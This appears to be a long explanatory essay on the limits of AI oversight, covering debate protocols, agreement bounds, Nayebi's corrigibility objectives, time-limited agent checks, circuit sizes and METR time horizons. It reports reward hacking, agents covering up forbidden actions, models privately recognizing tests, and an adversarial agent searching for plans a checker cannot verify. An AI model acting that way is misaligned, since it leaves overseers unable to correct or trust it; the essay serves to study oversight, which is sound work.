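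It may also be possible to make unstable arguments stable, much as error-correcting codes protect a message from noise. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question, or rephrasing it, and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but not with a bias that everyone shares. Similarly, 66 studies that all rely on the same faulty data set amount to one piece of evidence. UK AISI is looking for ways to recognize when evidence is independent, and for protocols that keep debaters from exploiting questions on which human judges are systematically wrong.

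### Experiments with model and human judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate using a classifier as the judge, which had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two AI agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the agents could not lie about the pixels, whereas debaters who use language can make false statements.

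Later experiments used questions about short stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debating models could read the story but the judge could not. The debaters had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time, so the judge could not just trust them. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. Earlier results were mixed. In one experiment, judges could look briefly at the story, and debate did not improve their accuracy. In another, which used the same set of questions as the 2024 study, debate did improve accuracy. In a third, both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

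These experiments are encouraging, but they test whether debate helps a judge who lacks information, not one who must follow a long chain of reasoning. A debater can often settle a dispute about a story by quoting a passage, but Bob has no passage to quote against the divisor argument. UK AISI has called for tests of prover-estimator debate with people and current AI systems, and for experiments on how much small changes affect the outcome. Obfuscated arguments arose in Barnes's early work on debate, but UK AISI still lists whether they arise in debates between AI systems as an open question.

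## Bringing many people and AI agents to agree on many objectives

An AI system with many users has to satisfy people who may disagree about how well it meets several standards. Even if everyone involved is honest, reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power, they still have to tell one another what they know.

### How quickly two honest reasoners agree

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people have the same prior probabilities, and their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. Later work, such as *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026), gives versions of this theorem in which approximate common knowledge leads to approximate agreement.

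Aumann's theorem leaves open how long two people must talk before they agree. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the conversation can be short. Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. After on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 messages, however many relevant facts they know. Messages of two bits each are enough.

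The proof uses the fact that rational people cannot predict which way new information will move an estimate. In Aaronson's example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Bob says 5%. Once Alice has told Bob her estimate, she should expect his next one to be 90% on average. Bob's new estimate is therefore Alice's plus a correction that averages zero, which raises the average square of the estimate. If they still differ by more than ε with probability δ, this average rises by at least δε². It cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

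People and AI agents can agree on an inaccurate estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in secret and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the open question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

### Adding objectives and agents

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this analysis to many agents and objectives. The model has four parts:

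- **M objectives**, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each belongs to a task and gives every state of that task a score between 0 and 1.
- **D states** in the largest task. A state might be a user's request together with everything the AI system has done so far.
- **N agents**, both people and AI systems. Each has its own prior probabilities and knows only part of the state.
- **Agreement** on every objective. For any two agents, the expected scores must differ by at most ε with a probability above 1 − δ.

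Nayebi proves a lower bound and an upper bound on the communication required. For some objectives and priors, every method needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

The upper bound says that agents can always agree after on the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²) messages.

The first term is the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. Each agent can learn something new at most about D times, since each time it separates states it could not tell apart before. With N agents, and up to about N messages before one of them learns something, this gives N²D messages per objective. The second term is the number of messages needed to reach agreement from that common prior.

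The table shows the effect of doubling M or N, assuming a million states, ε = δ = 0.1, and a value of 1 for the unknown constants in the bounds.

| | 5 objectives, 10 agents | 10 objectives, 10 agents | 5 objectives, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1,700 bits | 3,300 bits | 6,600 bits |
| Upper bound, first term | 500 million messages | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Upper bound, second term | 1.3 × 10^13 messages | 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^15 |

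The bounds here differ by a factor of several billion, although Nayebi describes them as closely matching. Much of the gap comes from pessimistic assumptions, such as messages travelling around a ring of agents. For N agents with a common prior, Aaronson's bound is on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents. If everyone communicates through a coordinator, d is 2, and applying this bound to every objective reduces the second term in the first column to about 100 million.

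A coordinator also weakens the lower bound. The first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves the bound with objectives that are sums of numbers known to different agents, and adds up the communication over all pairs of agents. But the pairs need not communicate separately. With ten agents, nine can send their numbers to the tenth, who adds them up and sends back the total. This takes 18 messages, although there are 45 pairs, so for these objectives communication grows with the number of agents, N, instead of N².

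The proof of the upper bound assumes that whenever two agents disagree, one of them will soon learn something from the other's messages. This may not happen if their priors differ. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob has any private information about a bent coin, but Alice's prior probability of heads is 60% and Bob's is 40%. They learn nothing about the coin from each other's announcements, so they disagree forever. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the agents' combined knowledge settles the question.

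### Does the cost have to grow with the number of states?

Nayebi also proves a lower bound that includes D:

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If D is exponential in the length of a task's description, so is this cost. But the bound covers only methods in which the agents first establish a common prior and each bit shifts the relative probability of any two states by at most a fixed factor. This excludes plain statements of fact. If Alice says "the valve is open" only when it is open, her message rules out every other state completely.

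Agents can sometimes agree using far fewer bits if they state directly what they have observed. Suppose a gauge has a million possible readings. Alice knows only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains the reading, and Bob knows only which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains it. This satisfies the theorem's conditions on what the agents know. If each names their pair, which takes about 19 bits each, both learn the exact reading and agree on every objective that depends on it. The factor D therefore comes from exchanging hints, and agents who can report what they have observed may avoid it.

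### Agents with limited computing power

These bounds do not include computing time. Aaronson also considers agents who can only calculate the quantity of interest in a given state and draw random states that fit what an agent knows. They use these samples to estimate what a perfect reasoner would say. A tiny sampling error could change a message if the perfect reasoner's estimate lies on the boundary between two messages, so the agents add random noise to hide such errors. The computing time does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

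Nayebi extends the method to many objectives and agents without a common prior. One term in the running time is exponential in N²D, and another is

B^(9M²N⁷/(δε)²),

where B, the number of samples at each branching point, is at least 40/ε. The δ here is the permitted chance of failure once the agents have a common prior. The type of noise matters too, since Nayebi found that uniform noise is not enough for the convergence proof.

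In Nayebi's example, two agents with a common prior discuss one objective, with ε = δ = 1/2. If the agents must be hard for an observer to distinguish from perfect reasoners, the bound is about 10^(10^13.3) calls to the two basic operations, a number with some 19 trillion digits.

This figure is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement is this hard. Aaronson expected that both the method and its analysis could be improved considerably. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives bounds that depend only on the desired accuracy, even when the agents estimate several quantities at once. Nayebi's comparison of methods lists it as suitable for agents with limited computing power and no common prior.

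### Why sampling misses rare dangers

Agents who learn by sampling tend to miss rare states. If a dangerous state comes up once in a million samples, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. People and an AI system could agree about everything they have examined and still score the dangerous state differently. An AI system that searches for high scores might find that state and exploit the error in its score. This is reward hacking, or earning a high measured reward without doing what people wanted.

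Nayebi proves that if two agents' priors differ by ν, some cases require on the order of 1/ν samples, which is exponential in D when ν is about e^(−D). Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

This number is exponentially large because the agents are assumed to differ about something extremely improbable, not because D itself is large. If a million states are equally likely, three million samples have a 95% chance of including any particular one. But with only 100 states, e^(−D) is about 4 × 10^(−44), and nobody would encounter a state that improbable by chance. Such a state matters only if something steers towards it, as an optimizing AI system may. People can also guard against a danger they already know about without sampling it, for example with a rule that limits a boiler's pressure.

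The result better supports Nayebi's practical advice to concentrate tests on the situations where errors would do the most harm. If testers can narrow their search to situations where the danger occurs once in 100 samples, they have a 95% chance of finding it with 300 samples.

### Are "all human values" too many?

Nayebi also concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends finding a small set of objectives that people can agree on. The lower bound on communication does not support this conclusion alone, because it grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 40 kilobytes for a thousand objectives and 40 megabytes for a million. It becomes exponential if the number of objectives is exponential, for example if each of exponentially many states needs its own objective. Nayebi mentions this case,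 but the theorem does not show that human values require that many objectives.

The number of objectives, M, also depends on how one counts them. In the model, an objective is any function that gives each state a score, so someone could combine everything people care about into a single score and reduce M to 1. Agreeing on that score might still be hard, but not because of the number of objectives.

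The bound also need not apply to objectives that share structure. The proof uses objectives that do not overlap, so agreeing on one does not help with the next. Human values often overlap. For example, a lie that harms a patient is both dishonest and unkind. Suppose 1,000 objectives are all weighted averages of the same ten features, and everyone knows the weights. Agents who agree on each feature to within ε then agree on all 1,000 objectives to within ε, with about a hundredth of the communication. The same restriction also reduces how much one person has to tell a machine about her reward. If the agents don't know the weights, they have to communicate those too, but only once, not for every state.

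Critics have pointed out that a language model may learn most of the information it needs about human values from its training text, so that people would only have to direct it to the right part of that information. The lower bound still requires the information to come from somewhere, but 30 trillion tokens of text contain hundreds of trillions of bits, and communication during training may be much easier than asking people. Other critics think it is more useful to ask how to keep D small, perhaps by describing the world with a few abstract variables.

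A short list of objectives is still easier to agree on and test than a long one. For instance, a coding assistant may need only a few.

### Five ranked objectives for corrigibility

Nayebi's main candidate for a small set of objectives is corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. In 2015 Soares and colleagues described a corrigible agent as one that shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, creates only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its goal. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer for agents that maximize a utility function and proved that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile environments. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead ranks five objectives and considers agents that see only part of the world's state.

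At each step, the agent can act, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself off. Its total score is a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions if task scores range from −1 to 1 and the smallest penalty for side effects is 0.1.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to people | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked | 34 |
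| Keep the off switch working | 0, or as low as −1 if the switch becomes less likely to work | 23 |
| Tell the truth | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Avoid irreversible effects | 0, or as low as −1 for large side effects | 21 |
| Do the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The agent loses 68 points if it acts without approval. Even if acting raised the scores for truth, side effects and the task from their lowest to their highest values, the agent would gain only 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 points. Waiting never harms the off switch, so acting can't gain any points there. Nayebi proves that, for a single step, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then maximizes the task score. This doesn't guarantee good results, because a person who approves every proposal will approve harmful ones too.

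Over several steps, the agent might accept a penalty now for higher scores later. Nayebi's proof excludes this only for agents that care very little about the future. The proof counts a score t steps ahead at γ^t of its value, and it requires the penalty for a side effect to exceed anything the agent could gain later. An appendix puts the limit on γ at one-third or less, but the ranking of the weights makes the limit stricter. The largest possible score per step is more than 4.5 times the fourth weight, and the bound on later gains is 2γ/(1 − γ) times that score. Since the penalty is at most the fourth weight, it can exceed the bound only if γ is below one-tenth. For agents with a larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards, but clipping present and future rewards equally would also reduce the present penalty.

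The agent's objectives and planning will also contain errors. The bound on the probability of failure is proportional to these errors but grows exponentially with the number of steps. When γ is below one-tenth, the multiplier for ten steps is more than a billion.

An agent that applied the four safety objectives separately at each step would avoid this problem, because the single-step proof would cover each decision. Critics doubt that developers know how to train an agent that plans ahead for its task but considers safety only one step at a time.

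Both the single-step and multi-step guarantees for learned objectives assume that the agent's scores are nearly right in every history. Nayebi's own argument about rare states implies that sampling cannot cover every history. Using few objectives therefore reduces M but leaves the problem of a large D. Nayebi acknowledges that agents that use tools for several hours will need richer training data than chat assistants.

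### Checking an agent for a limited time

An attacker might replace an agent's objectives, so an overseer may want to check whether an agent will ever misbehave without trusting its design. No program can do this correctly for every agent. Given any program P, someone could build an agent that runs P, then disables its off switch if P halts. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

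Whether an agent will violate corrigibility becomes decidable if the overseer only asks about the next H steps. Nayebi's test runs the agent repeatedly in a simulator and records whether the agent violates corrigibility within H steps. The test adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and passes the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. It needs on the order of log(2/δ)/ε² runs, where δ is here the permitted chance of a bad estimate and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 4,000 steps per run, the test needs about 530 runs and two million steps in total, ignoring constants.

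Contrary to Nayebi's claim, this test does not determine in randomized polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is zero, because an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten will usually pass. A finite horizon makes the question decidable, but no other fast test is likely to work either, for much the same reason as in Yao's hardness proof. An agent could choose true-or-false values at random and misbehave only if they satisfy a 3-SAT formula, so a fast test would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

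As with random tests of a network, sampling can still show that violations are rare. Without privacy noise, 3,000 runs of 4,000 steps each (12 million steps in total) with no violation show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 has a violation. With the noise, the number of runs grows with the square of the desired precision, so the same check takes millions of runs. In either case, an agent designed to misbehave at step 4,001 would pass, because each run ends before that step.

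## Are the restricted quantities small in real AI systems?

A fixed-parameter algorithm helps an overseer only if its parameter is small in the systems that need checking. Researchers have counted the connections in circuits and timed the tasks that AI agents can finish. They know much less about how many features human values depend on, and even less about the world models of AI agents.

### Circuits in ordinary language models

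Most published circuits of language models are sets of connections between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 such circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers removed the connections that affected the output least, which left circuits with 29–32% of the connections in the smallest model and 2.5–3.2% in the largest.

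The circuits grew with model size, even though they made up a smaller percentage of the model's connections. By the usual way of counting, they grew from roughly 1,100 connections in the smallest Pythia model to 6,600 in the largest, while the total number of connections rose from about 3,600 to about 231,000.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single exam question. On astronomy questions, circuits found by a standard method needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of the model, to do better than randomly chosen ones. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found from a paraphrase of a question can work when the one found from the original question fails. Sampling methods based on this observation found circuits about 20 times smaller. Published circuit sizes therefore depend on the search method as well as the network.

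Circuit sizes also depend on how closely the circuit must match the network (its faithfulness). *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two versions of a network with GPT-2's layout. On a sentence-completion task, both versions needed the same number of connections to reach 85% faithfulness. On a number-comparison task, one version needed four times as many connections as the other to reach 95%.

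| Network | Behavior | Connections in network | Connections in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Continuing a repeated sequence | about 3,600 | about 1,100 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Continuing a repeated sequence | about 231,000 | about 6,600 |
| GPT-2 layout, two versions | Comparing numbers, 95% faithful | 32,491 | 2,000 and 8,000 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | One exam question, about 60% of performance | 386,713 | about 5,000 |

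Circuits of this size are too big for an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of connections. Even if each connection multiplied the time by only 1.1, a circuit of 1,000 connections would multiply it by more than 10^41.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, which involved choosing between two ways to continue a program, the researchers pruned the models to the smallest circuit they could find that still did the task well. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

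One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and each node is a single neuron or channel rather than a whole attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. With only 12 nodes, an overseer could test all 4,096 subsets of them.

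Understanding a circuit can also reveal how a model will fail. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a very long list would dilute this average. Long lists did cause errors in this model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. They also expect the circuits for complex behaviors in more capable models to be extremely large. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually,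 which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse training might be less necessary if ordinary networks are easier to interpret than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that about 90% of these outputs have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. He warns that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job.

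These findings make a circuit easier to read, but the circuit for a behavior can still contain thousands of neurons with one function each.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gives several reasons:

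- Safety teams already need interpretability to understand misaligned behavior, catch it in training and use, and predict how training will affect later models.
- Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.
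- AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is working better. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

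Two leading teams have given up on complete explanations, which is weak evidence that the relevant circuits are not small. It is weak because most of Lindsey's reasons for giving up are about urgency and would hold even if complete explanations were merely slow to produce.

### How many factors describe human preferences

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Several recent designs describe preferences with a limited number of factors. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits preferences into components by finding the directions in which the data vary most. *VRM* (2026) assumes that people weigh a set of objectives and also judge each answer by a few features, such as coherence and fluency.

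*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) models how preferences differ between people using a table that links facts about a person to features of an answer. With 1,000 facts and 1,000 features, the table has a million entries. If five underlying factors determine all the entries, about 10,000 numbers are enough to specify the table.

Designers choose the number of factors in these methods, so the designs do not show that human values have few dimensions. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* justifies its choice by citing earlier findings that a few factors often govern how preferences vary, but it assumes this rather than measuring it.

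Even a model that fits people's ratings well could miss what matters most. Suppose ten factors account for 95% of the variation in the ratings. The other 5% might be random disagreement, but it might also include whether an answer helps someone build a weapon, which matters in so few conversations that it barely affects the total variation. A study of how people differ would also miss the dislike of being lied to if everyone shares it.

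The factors are also combinations of features that a large network computes. With ten factors, the weights are easy to find, but an overseer may still not know what each factor measures. The value alignment tests described earlier require features that the person and the robot share.

### How long and how deep AI tasks are

The best measurements are of task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks and has each AI agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's probability of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is one half.

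*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post METR published in November 2026, presents an updated evaluation with much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

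Time horizons have also started growing faster. *metr time horizons now 10x year* cites METR's original estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *WeirdML Time Horizons* measures horizons on a different set of machine learning tasks and finds a doubling time of about five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6. The 38-hour estimate is three times METR's figure for the same model, partly because the tasks differ and partly because a language model estimated how long people would need.

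Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

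The effort debate requires depends on a task's depth, which these studies do not measure. In the drug review with five levels of claims, one debate has at least a 1 in 880 chance of exposing a lie. With ten levels, this minimum falls to about 1 in 780,000. Increasing the number of studies at each level from 99 to 9,900, with the same two-thirds majority, would hardly change it. A tenfold increase in task length could therefore barely affect an overseer's chance of exposing a lie or sharply reduce it, depending on whether the task gets wider or deeper.

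METR's tasks are probably deeper than most work of the same length, because METR excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems.

So far, however, agents do their longest work on tasks where a program can check the result, and a judge can handle great depth on those tasks. Agents are weaker on tasks that people have to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models catch up on such tasks, overseers will face deep chains of judgment, which take the most effort to check.

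### What an agent keeps track of

World-model size is the least studied of the four quantities, and researchers have no agreed way to count the states that a language model distinguishes. The number of situations the model could be in is huge. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^4000 different texts of 1,000 words, and an agent may have read far more than 1,000 words before it acts.

A model may need to store very little information for one narrow task. In the circuit that closes strings, the relevant state is one bit, for a single or double quote mark. In the circuit for brackets, it is one number representing the list's nesting depth.

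But a general-purpose model also represents things that its task does not require. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions included facts inferable from the conversation, such as the user's gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. An overseer who models a coding agent's world as the files it edits would leave out what the agent represents about the overseer.

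### Minds are a poor guide to AI systems

People guess one another's goals quickly, so cognitive scientists expect the relevant parameters to be small. Overseers of AI systems have no comparable record of success. When a language model answers a question quickly, that shows answering it is feasible, but explaining the answer can be much harder. Similarly, finding a multilayer perceptron's smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, even though running the perceptron is easy.

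There are also plausible reasons why human parameters stay small. Evolution gave people similar needs, and culture gives them shared goals and conventions, so someone who sees a stranger running towards a bus has few explanations to consider. People who want to be understood also choose clear signals.

AI training rewards performance and usually does nothing to keep a network easy to explain. The sparse models suggest that competition even discourages making networks easy to explain, since getting small circuits takes 100 times the computation or more. Some of the restricted quantities also grow with capability. The Pythia circuits grew about sixfold between the smallest and largest models, and the length of the tasks that agents can complete is growing much faster.

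Progress doesn't always make networks harder to understand, though. Cammarata retrained an old image-recognition network, keeping its size and training data the same but adding design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. In larger versions, several neurons for particular kinds of car replaced a single neuron for cars in general, so there were more neurons to explain, though each was easier to understand.

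### Typical cases and chosen cases

The hardness results in the earlier sections are mostly about the worst case, and some evidence suggests that typical cases are easier. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search for a circuit, they usually got different connections, but the resulting circuits were interchangeable. In every model above 70 million parameters, the core that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. This redundancy helps an overseer find a working circuit, but it doesn't help them find the smallest one.

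The way researchers test circuits can make the task look easier than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their text descriptions to AI agents and asked the agents to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. However, the descriptions are not guaranteed to be accurate, and Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

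METR's data suggest that a task's length is only part of what makes it difficult. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some other property separates the easy tasks from the hard ones, but nobody has identified it well enough to use it as a parameter.

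"Typical" also depends on where the cases come from. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses a result from Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model worsened its predictions by only 2.9%. According to the post, researchers originally wanted interpretability to catch harmful behavior in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text provides little information about those situations.

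The difference matters most if a system works against its overseer. Suppose a checking method works on all but one in a million plans. If an agent chooses its plans without regard to oversight, the method will almost never fail. But an agent that can examine a million plans and recognize the ones the method cannot check has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Hard cases can also take little computation to make, like the product of two secret primes in Alice's divisor argument. The cover-ups Lindsey mentions show that AI systems sometimes try to hide what they did, but not that any system has deliberately sought out computationally hard cases, which would take more skill.

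### Keeping the parameters small on purpose

A fixed-parameter guarantee covers every case in which the parameter is small, including cases an adversary has chosen. An overseer who can enforce a limit on the parameter therefore does not need to assume that cases are typical. Whether she can enforce that limit depends on whether she can measure the parameter.

| Quantity | How to limit it | Can the overseer check the limit? |
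|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | Train with few nonzero weights | She can count the weights, but finding the smallest circuit is intractable |
| Features in the reward | Train on a reward with a short list of features | Yes for the training reward, but the trained system may pursue something else |
| Depth and sensitivity of an argument | Reject arguments above a set limit | Yes, if the argument comes as explicit claims and subclaims |
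| World model | Restrict the agent's tools and the information it receives | Yes for what it receives, but not for what it infers |

**Designing for small parameters** may be practical if it only has to cover part of a system. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception. In a simple version of this, they took an ordinary model that was already trained and trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's channel for single or double quotation marks and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. So far the method has worked only on small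 models and simple tasks.

Splitting tasks can turn one long job into many short ones, each with fewer goals, states and steps. A company could have separate agents write the parts of a program and check each part against a short specification. This works well for work that METR does not count as long, but less well for debugging, where nobody knows the later steps until the earlier ones are done. Someone also has to check that the parts are safe in combination, which can be as hard as the original task.

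**Rejecting answers that cannot be checked** makes the AI system responsible for giving checkable ones. In the random-check version of debate, Alice loses immediately if her argument is too sensitive to errors, so she gains nothing by making it intractable. The overseer can reject her answer without knowing whether it is wrong.

Refusal also discards correct answers. With a sensitivity limit of 4, the judge would accept the review in which 66 of 99 studies favor a drug and reject the one in which 50 do, even if both are accurate. A company could tolerate this if most useful work fell below the limit, or if AI systems could rewrite their arguments to meet it. Otherwise, with each refusal the company loses work that a less careful competitor would accept, and the pressure to raise the limit will grow as agents take on longer tasks.
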